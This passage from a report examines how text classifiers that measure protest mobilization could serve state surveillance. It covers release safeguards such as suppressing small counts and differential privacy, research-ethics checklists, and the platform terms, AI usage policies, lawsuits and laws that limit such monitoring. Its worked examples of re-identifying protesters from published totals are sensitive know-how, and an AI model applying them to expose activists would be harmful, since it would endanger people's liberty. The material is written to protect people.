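Another option is to host the classifier on a website where people submit a post and receive a label, as Rogers and her colleagues suggested for activists. But a censor could submit posts and train a classifier on the labels. With a limit of 100 posts a day per user, a censor would need nine days to collect as many labels as the Russian study used. The team would have to set a much lower limit or open the service only to people it knows.

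Delaying publication works well for information that soon loses its value, such as the time and place of a march, which are of little use to police a week later. Names and memberships remain dangerous for much longer, as the Russian case shows, so a fixed delay of a year or two would be arbitrary. Tying release to circumstances is better, such as whether the movement still organizes protests and whether the authorities still prosecute people for the earlier ones. Waiting also gives tools for identifying writers time to improve, so a team that waits five years should test again whether anyone can trace the posts.

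### How a total can expose a person

Publishing only totals avoids most of these problems, but small totals can still identify individuals. So a team that counts the accounts in a district whose owners say they joined a banned march might withhold any figure below five.

| Place | Accounts reporting that they marched |
|---|---|
| Town A | 8 |
| Town B | 5 |
| Town C | Withheld |
| Whole district | 14 |

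Anyone can subtract the other towns' counts, 8 and 5, from the district total of 14 and find that one person in Town C reported marching. If the police know of only one activist there, they may conclude that it was her, even if she deleted the post the next morning. The minimum group size did not hide Town C's count because the team also published the district total. The team should have withheld that total or a second town's count.

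A large group can be exposed too. If the team reports that all 12 active accounts on a workplace forum called for a strike, the employer learns that each of them did. The minimum should therefore apply both to the number of accounts the classifier flags and to the number it doesn't.

Differential privacy protects against subtraction and similar tricks by adding random noise to each figure. Formally, if two datasets differ only in one person's data, the probability of any published result may differ between them by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the team chooses. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

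With ε = 1, the team can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which changes a count by less than 3 about 95 percent of the time. Town C's count of 1 might come out as 3 or −1. An officer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the activist was in the data could become at most 73 percent sure after seeing the figure. To get the district total, the team adds up the noisy town figures, because an exact total would reveal more than the requirement allows.

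This calculation assumes that each person can change a count by at most 1, so the team has to count accounts rather than posts. Someone with several accounts gets less protection.

Protection also weakens with every release. If the team publishes a figure every day for 30 days, each with an ε of 1, and the same person may be counted in all of them, the total ε is 30, which guarantees practically nothing. Keeping the month's total at 1 would require noise 30 times as large, enough to move a daily count by up to about 90. This much noise would make a small town's daily figures useless but hardly affect a national count of 20,000. A single monthly figure for the town would need only the original noise. Teams should therefore publish daily figures for large areas and monthly ones for small areas.

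Neither method hides facts about a whole group. If 400 people in one town call for a protest, an accurate total will show it, and the authorities may send police there without knowing anyone's name. When that is a realistic danger, the team has to merge the town with its neighbours or leave it out.

### What checklists and ethics boards ask

Conferences increasingly make authors answer questions about misuse. In ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which covers the main conferences on language processing, authors state whether their paper discusses risks. The checklist gives surveillance as an example of a risk and gated release as a remedy. Authors are also asked to discuss possible harms if a search could identify the people who wrote the data. The checklist is partly based on one for reusing data by Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), whose first author also led the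 Russian study.

The checklist's questions are good, but authors are asked only to discuss a risk, not to reduce it, and they may answer "no" if they justify it. Its standard for anonymizing data, that identifying someone should be "impossible without significant effort", has also become harder to meet, because identification can now take only a few dollars' worth of computing.

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, suggest asking more directly whether companies or governments can use anything researchers created for surveillance. For a mobilization classifier, the answer is almost always yes. The checklist attached to Pera and Aiello's paper asks whether they discussed misuse but doesn't list surveillance as an example, so they could answer "yes" after discussing only propaganda.

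The definition of dual use in *Thorny Roses* is less helpful than the paper's question. It focuses on "violence" and sets aside "sanction", meaning harm that people in power consider justified, such as a penalty for breaking a rule. Read literally, the definition would exclude a prison sentence like Lu Yuyu's.

The survey behind the proposal suggests that many researchers need prompting to consider misuse. Among the 48 people who completed it in 2022, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but 46 percent thought about it often or always. About a third took no steps to prevent misuse. People working on text mining and information extraction, the areas closest to this kind of measurement, rated their tasks among the least vulnerable to misuse, even though they named surveillance as one of the harms. The sample is small, and each area's rating may come from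 only a few people. Kaffee and colleagues also suspect that people already interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, so researchers in general may do even less.

According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conference began publishing completed checklists with accepted papers, so readers can now check some of the answers. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Pera and Aiello answer in their checklist that they discuss the cost of misclassification in their results section, but that section compares accuracy and computing time and doesn't consider how a wrong flag could harm a writer. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists dual use as a possible ethical issue and tells reviewers to apply the association's code of ethics instead of national law. A reviewer can therefore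 object to a surveillance use that is legal where the authors work.

Research ethics boards mainly protect a study's subjects. In the United States, research on data that doesn't identify anyone falls outside their review. US rules also tell boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board may therefore review how a team stores user names without considering who will use the classifier.

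SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a recommendation from a federal advisory committee, urges review boards to consider serious risks to people who aren't research subjects. It acknowledges that findings from unidentifiable data can still harm a group, and says researchers, their institutions, funders and journal editors share responsibility for preventing this. Each may assume that another is handling it.

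Kaffee and colleagues describe an alternative called an Ethics and Society Review, which examines a project's effects on society at the proposal stage, when the team can still decide not to collect identifiers. But nobody can know that early whether a movement will be active when the paper comes out, so the team needs a second review before release.

### A release procedure

The following steps would take a small team perhaps two weeks.

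1. **Before collecting data, decide which identifiers the study needs.** Delete the others at once, and read the grant agreement to see whether the funder can demand the data. The US Army Research Office, for example, helped to fund the Russian study.
2. **Compare the model with a substitute.** Give a current open-weight model the guidelines and score both models on the same hand-labelled posts, looking separately at calls to action and intentions. The test needs a few hundred true examples of each. If the trained model is no better and not much faster, releasing it adds little risk.
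3. **Try to trace the writers.** Ask a colleague to search for 100 of the posts intended for release. If the colleague finds none, up to about 3 percent of all the posts may still be traceable. If the colleague finds several, reword the posts and test again, or keep them behind a gate.
4. **Ask people who know the movement.** They can say whether it is still active, which words are codes and which small groups the totals might expose. Don't name local helpers unless they want the credit and understand the risk.
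5. **Release each item separately.** Publish the guidelines, prompts, accuracy figures and large-area totals openly, after removing any code words still in use. Put traceable posts, and models trained on an active movement, behind a gate. Don't release account lists or membership records.
6. **Set a date to review the decision.** The team can open a gate later if the danger passes, so in doubtful cases it should start with the more restricted option.

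Under this procedure, Pera and Aiello could still have released their code, codebook and RoBERTa models openly, but they would first have tested whether a search could trace the comments. Rogers and her colleagues would still have withheld the Russian data but could have published their guidelines publicly.

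## Rules that could restrain use: platforms, AI companies and law

An agency that monitors a movement on social media needs posts, a tool to sort them, and legal authority to act on the results. Platforms control most of the posts, AI companies control some of the models, and legislatures and courts set the limits of the agency's authority. A rule from any of them restrains the agency only if it binds the agency or its supplier and someone can notice a breach.

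### Platforms and the Geofeedia affair

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold police forces software that placed social media posts on a map. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published records it had obtained from California police departments. The records showed that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had supplied Geofeedia with feeds of public posts, and that the company had advertised its product as a way to monitor protests. In one sales document, Geofeedia described how police in Baltimore County had used social media photographs and facial recognition during the unrest over Freddie Gray's death in 2015 to identify people with outstanding warrants, whom they arrested directly from the crowd.

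Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's feeds in September, after the ACLU told them what it had found, and Twitter did the same on the day the ACLU published its findings. Geofeedia soon laid off about half its staff. Twitter then restated that developers must not use its data to track or profile protesters, and in March 2017 Facebook and Instagram added a ban on surveillance tools to their developer terms.

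The platforms' bans on surveillance are broad. X's developer agreement, in the versions published up to 2025, forbids any public body, or any company serving one, to use X data for surveillance. Under the agreement, surveillance includes investigating users and tracking, or sending alerts about, protests, rallies and community organizing meetings. Meta's platform terms forbid surveillance, including processing data about people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security, and also forbid supplying tools for it. Reddit's 2024 public content policy bars the company's partners from using posts for government surveillance or to identify users. Platforms often revise such terms, so anyone who depends on a clause should check the current version.

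X also tells developers not to infer a user's political beliefs or trade union membership, but it allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. A researcher who counts calls to action per week is therefore less likely to break these rules than one who labels each account as a supporter or an opponent.

The exceptions weaken these bans considerably. Dataminr, which sent Los Angeles police alerts about Gaza protests, had privileged access to Twitter's data for years, and Twitter once owned a stake in the company. X's agreement appears to forbid such alerts, but Dataminr describes its product as news, and the ban has little effect if X accepts that description. All the platforms also hand over data in response to valid legal orders.

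Developer terms also bind only those who agree to them. In 2023 Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to copy data from over 600,000 Facebook users. Fake accounts break Meta's terms, but a company may not need them to collect public data. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled, in Meta's case against the data company Bright Data, that Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Collection is even easier on Bluesky, where anyone can connect to the stream of public posts.

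Platforms also have difficulty detecting misuse, because they can see how much data a customer downloads but not who reads the results. In the Geofeedia case, the evidence came from public records requests, which work only where the police have to answer them. Restrictions on data can hurt researchers more than governments. Most researchers lost affordable access to Twitter's data in 2023, and a university is less likely than a security service to risk collecting posts without permission.

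### What AI companies forbid

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's public policies from autumn 2025 with the policy released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The Llama policy is older, but it is the relevant one for the "Peer Review" case because the code named that model.

| Policy | Surveillance | Political profiling | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No monitoring or profiling of people's private or sensitive information without authorization | No classifying of individuals by social behaviour or traits, including inferring sensitive attributes | Unclear on totals about a movement |
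| Anthropic, September 2025 | No tracking of a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and no finding of content for a government to censor | No inferring of political opinions from biometric data, and no scoring of people's social behaviour without notice or consent | Separate terms for some government customers |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | No espionage, and no collecting or inferring of sensitive information without the rights and consents the law requires | No separate rule | A police force may have the legal right under its own country's law |

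OpenAI's wording applies most directly to profiling protesters, because it covers inferences from any kind of data. Anthropic's rule on political opinions covers only biometric data such as faces, though its ban on tracking communications could apply to monitoring an activist's posts. Meta's policy largely defers to local law, so it gives little protection where that law permits repression. In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors.

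It is hard to apply any of these policies to a single request, because a question that is legitimate from a political scientist, such as "Is this post a call to action?", is dangerous from a secret police officer. OpenAI could recognize the "Peer Review" accounts because their users also typed sales pitches that explained what the tool was for. An operator who submitted only posts and a labelling instruction would look much like a researcher. If OpenAI refused all such requests, it would mostly block research.

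### Account bans and open-weight models

OpenAI enforces its policy mainly by banning accounts, as it did in that case. A ban takes away a service the users evidently found useful, and publishing the case warns other companies. But the users can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. A ban's effect therefore depends on how much of the work ran through OpenAI.

The monitoring tool's code mostly called Llama, so most of the monitoring apparently didn't run on OpenAI's models. The account that debugged the tool also worked on code that referred to two Chinese models, Qwen and an unspecified one from DeepSeek. OpenAI acknowledges that measuring the operation's effect would require information from others, including whoever operates the open-source models.

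Meta could not supply that information either. Once someone has downloaded Llama, the model runs on that person's machine and sends no prompts back to Meta, so Meta has no account to close and no log to search. It can end the user's licence and sue, but first it has to learn who the user is, and ending the licence doesn't delete the downloaded copy. Training the model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help much either, because sorting posts looks harmless and anyone who has the model can train the refusals away.

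### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments can also negotiate their own terms. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested whether a company can insist on a ban on domestic surveillance. The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

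US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Their contracts allowed some uses that Anthropic's public policy did not, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

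In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

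Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) why the company would not rely on the word "lawful". He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal. The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping phones without a warrant is generally illegal, but reading millions of public posts is mostly legal, so "all lawful uses" would allow it.

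On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Congress created the designation to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. The department used two statutes with separate procedures for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

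Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left only the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because the memorandum's author had emailed Anthropic two days later to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

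Anthropic lost the other case. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, in an order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges acknowledged that Anthropic was designated because it had refused to authorize mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 25 September they upheld the designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One of the three judges dissented.

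On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from covered Pentagon contracts under the statute at issue in Washington, whatever happens to Lin's ruling on the other statute.

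Neither decision entitles a company to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Lin said the department is free to choose another supplier, and EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she left open whether limits on use are themselves protected speech. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a pending defence spending bill would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still buy from a company that accepts them.

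Anthropic could hardly have enforced its clause even if it had kept it. The court found that the limit is purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an analyst used Claude to sort Americans' posts about a protest, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak or from the department itself.

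This also weakens the government's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a better argument for the department's side, that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had proposed having the department call the company in real time to request exceptions, which could be unworkable in combat. Thayer's objection is much weaker against a limit on monitoring Americans at home, where officials usually have time to ask a judge.

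OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and then added terms on surveillance in early March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a clause that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another bars deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies, which addresses Amodei's main example. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

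The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for a programme aimed at foreigners that also collects Americans' posts. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised further doubts about what the company would allow. Neither company's Pentagon terms would govern ICE's monitoring of its critics, because ICE belongs to a different department. EFF argues that Congress should set limits on surveillance by statute, rather than leave them to private negotiations between the military and an AI company.

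### Political opinions in European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to anyone who processes personal data within its scope, whichever model they use. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this prohibition also covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly. A file that labels named accounts as calling for a climate march would very probably count as such data.

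One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It plausibly applies to someone who writes under their own name that they will join a march. It is much less likely to apply if a model infers a person's politics from comments about religion and rent, because the person never published that conclusion. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court read the exception narrowly, requiring that the person clearly chose to make the information available to the general public. Even when the exception applies, whoever processes the data still needs a legal basis and a specific purpose.

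Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A European university can therefore measure mobilization, but the law may still restrict how it uses public posts.

A separate 2016 directive allows police to process data on political opinions only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The processing must also be authorized by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data the person has manifestly made public. National security lies outside EU law, so a domestic intelligence service may be bound only by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

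National data protection authorities can inspect files and impose fines, and individuals can ask what data an organization holds about them. But police can restrict their answers to protect an investigation, so a person under observation may never find out. Authorities may also struggle to enforce their decisions against foreign companies. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photos of faces from social media, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

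### Does inference from text escape the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, trade union membership and other sensitive traits. It defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban therefore covers a program that infers people's political opinions from their faces, but not one that infers them from their posts.

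The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this reading. According to their discussion of the Act's limits on emotion recognition, inferring emotions from the content of a text doesn't use biometric data, but inferring them from the way someone types does. A classifier for calls to action would therefore not count as biometric, though a system that identified writers by their typing rhythm might.

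Two other bans don't depend on biometrics. One forbids predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. This could cover a score for "proclivity for violence" of the kind ICE requested, unless the score supported a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The other forbids scoring people on their social behaviour over time when the scoring leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A police force that denied permits to anyone who had often posted about protests could well breach this ban, though counting protest posts would not breach it.

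The Act also lists "high-risk" uses, including profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, and assessing whether someone is likely to offend. Agencies may run systems for these uses, but the systems need documentation, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A tool that lists the likely organizers of an illegal rally would probably fall into this category, but a tool that produces only a weekly total for a city would be hard to fit into it.

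The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on the listed high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. An agency would need to check the amended text before deciding which duties apply to it.

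The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security and those developed solely for scientific research. Even where it applies, outsiders would have trouble finding a breach, because law enforcement registers its high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

### European exports and access for researchers

Since 2021, EU export rules have covered "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems. A company needs a licence to export items on the EU's control list. It may also need one for an unlisted item if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company's own checks reveal such a use, it must tell the authorities.

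This rule fits spyware much better than a text classifier. A general language model isn't specially designed for surveillance, and a seller could argue that reading public posts isn't covert. A finished product that secretly profiles activists would be easier to control under the rule. But the rule covers only exports from the EU, so it could not have stopped a Chinese developer from building a tool in China with a model downloaded from an American company.

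The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. Approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and study risks that the platforms create in the EU. Another provision gives qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

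A police force couldn't apply for data in its own name, but a university team funded by a security service might be able to, provided it disclosed its funder. This process is a better check than the word "academic" in a platform's terms, and it gives researchers a legal route to data that doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill. But the study has to concern a systemic risk, such as effects on elections or civic debate, so curiosity about why a movement grew would not be enough.

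### Watching public speech under American law

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but police generally need no warrant to read a post that anyone can see. Reading all of a person's posts may be different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. Years of posts can also reveal a great deal, but people choose to publish them, while phone users hardly choose to leave a trail of locations. Neither agencies nor protesters can therefore be sure whether courts would require a warrant for reading public posts on a large scale.

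The First Amendment protects most of what protesters write, including angry criticism and abstract support for violence. But protesters who challenge monitoring in court have difficulty showing that monitoring alone causes a legal injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of an Army programme that collected information about civilian protests argued that the programme discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs had shown no specific harm or threat of it.

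People have a much stronger case once the government acts against them. Migrant Justice obtained a settlement after ICE arrested its members, and the academic associations won their case over the deportation of students. Both needed evidence that officials had acted because of protected speech. The unions challenging the monitoring of visa holders also say that their members have stopped posting. They must persuade a court that this is more than the general discouragement rejected in *Laird*.

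The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to regulating the files. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person permits it, or the record falls within an authorized law enforcement activity. ICE would presumably rely on the law enforcement exception to keep records of threats against its officers. It would be harder to justify a file on someone who had only criticized the agency. The Act does not protect foreign students, which is a serious gap because they have been among the main targets.

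A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, covers many state and local police intelligence databases that receive federal money. It bars police from using them to store information about a person's or group's political views unless the information directly relates to crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person or group is involved. The standard is sensible, but it governs criminal intelligence files, not every search or bulletin. A police analyst could read thousands of posts about a march without falling under the rule, as long as the analyst kept none of them in such a file.

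Internal watchdogs can enforce limits that no outsider could invoke. For example, the Postal Service's inspector general could fault its protest-related searches without anyone having to prove that a particular protester was harmed.

### International guidance on protests

The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects peaceful assembly. In its General Comment 37 of 2020, the committee says that people keep a right to privacy when they protest in public, and that this right applies when social media is monitored for information about who takes part in peaceful assemblies. It calls for independent and transparent oversight of decisions to collect personal data, and says that surveillance should not be used to intimidate participants.

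This is the most direct statement on mobilization measurement in any of these rules, but the committee can't fine anyone or order an agency to delete a file. China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. Russia and the United States have ratified it, although the US declared that people can't enforce its main provisions directly in American courts.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding, decided a closely related case in 2023, *Glukhin v. Russia*. In 2019, police monitoring the internet had found pictures on Telegram of a man travelling on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. He said they used facial recognition to identify him and later to arrest him on the metro. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by then, so the judgment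 is more useful to people in the 46 countries still bound by it.

### A proposal to ban population-wide sentiment analysis

*Stop the Chill* (27 October 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the US Congress prohibit any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using or buying AI tools that analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The group compares such tools to a dragnet because they examine everyone and flag opinions instead of following a suspect's trail. It argues that limited staff and inaccurate software used to restrict this kind of monitoring, and that AI is removing both limits.

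The proposed ban on purchases has an advantage over the rules described so far because compliance can be checked against contracts and budgets before anyone gets hurt. A person challenging surveillance in court, by contrast, has to show harm, and a platform has to discover what its customers do with the data. The ban would also apply to an open-weight model on a police computer, although that would be harder to detect because the police wouldn't need to buy anything. Almost every large American police force receives some federal money, so the ban would apply widely.

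The main weakness is the term "sentiment analysis". It clearly covers a tool that labels posts as hostile or friendly to the police, but arguably not a classifier that detects calls to action, because "see you all in the square on Saturday" expresses no particular sentiment. Suppliers could also rename their products. Even one of the group's own examples, the Postal Service's 2021 programme, fits the term poorly, since the searches known to have exceeded its authority used protest keywords.

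The phrase "whole populations" leaves another gap because it doesn't cover smaller groups. A police force could select 3,000 followers of a tenants' group and score each person's attitude to the authorities. This would be more dangerous to activists than a citywide scan, because a larger share of the people flagged would belong to the movement.

Police would object that the ban goes too far in other respects. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes labelling posts as "threatening" in its description of the tools, so a broad law might ban software that finds death threats. An exception for explicit threats against identifiable people would deal with this. A police chief might also want anonymous totals to learn whether residents trust the force, but a survey would measure this better because people who post are a poor sample of a city.

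The Constitution also limits this method. Congress may attach conditions to its grants, but it must state them clearly, relate them to the purpose of the money, and keep the penalty small enough that states have a real choice. It could probably withhold policing grants from a force that breaks the rule, but threatening unrelated funds would invite a lawsuit. Congress can regulate federal agencies directly, without a grant condition. The law should name them to avoid disputes over whether a federal agency counts as "receiving" federal money.

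A better rule would restrict what agencies do to people, for example by forbidding police to record or infer a named person's political views or participation in lawful protest without reasonable suspicion of a crime. This would extend the standard in Part 23 to every search, purchase and bulletin, regardless of what the software is called. Agencies could still count posts without storing names. The law could also require agencies to publish their contracts and let an inspector examine their search logs, so that breaches could be detected.

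### Which rule would have reached which case

The table shows how the rules apply to the main documented cases. "Reached" means the rule covered the conduct and someone could realistically have enforced it.

| Case | Closest rule | Would it have reached the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Geofeedia's protest maps | Platform terms | Yes, once the ACLU had obtained police records |
| Dataminr's alerts to Los Angeles police | X's ban on alerts about protests | On its wording, but not if X treats the alerts as news |
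| "Peer Review" monitoring assistant | OpenAI's policy and Llama's licence | It reached the ChatGPT accounts, but not a tool running on Llama |
| Leaked classification dataset on a Baidu server | UN guidance | No, since China has not ratified the covenant |
| Imprisonment of Lu Yuyu for listing protests | UN guidance | No, for the same reason |
| Roskomnadzor's search for calls to anti-war rallies | The covenant and, until September 2022, the European Convention | On paper, with no effective way to stop it |
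| Postal Service's protest searches | Limits on the service's legal authority | Yes, but only after the searches |
| ICE's arrests of Migrant Justice members | First Amendment | Partly, through a settlement after the arrests |
| ICE's count of negative references | Privacy Act, or the proposed sentiment ban | The Privacy Act only if ICE kept files on individuals, the ban probably |
| Screening of student visa holders | First Amendment | The court reached the deportation policy, while the challenge to monitoring is separate |
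| Philadelphia bulletin on data centres | 28 CFR Part 23 | Doubtful, since the rule covers intelligence files and the analysts used published reports |
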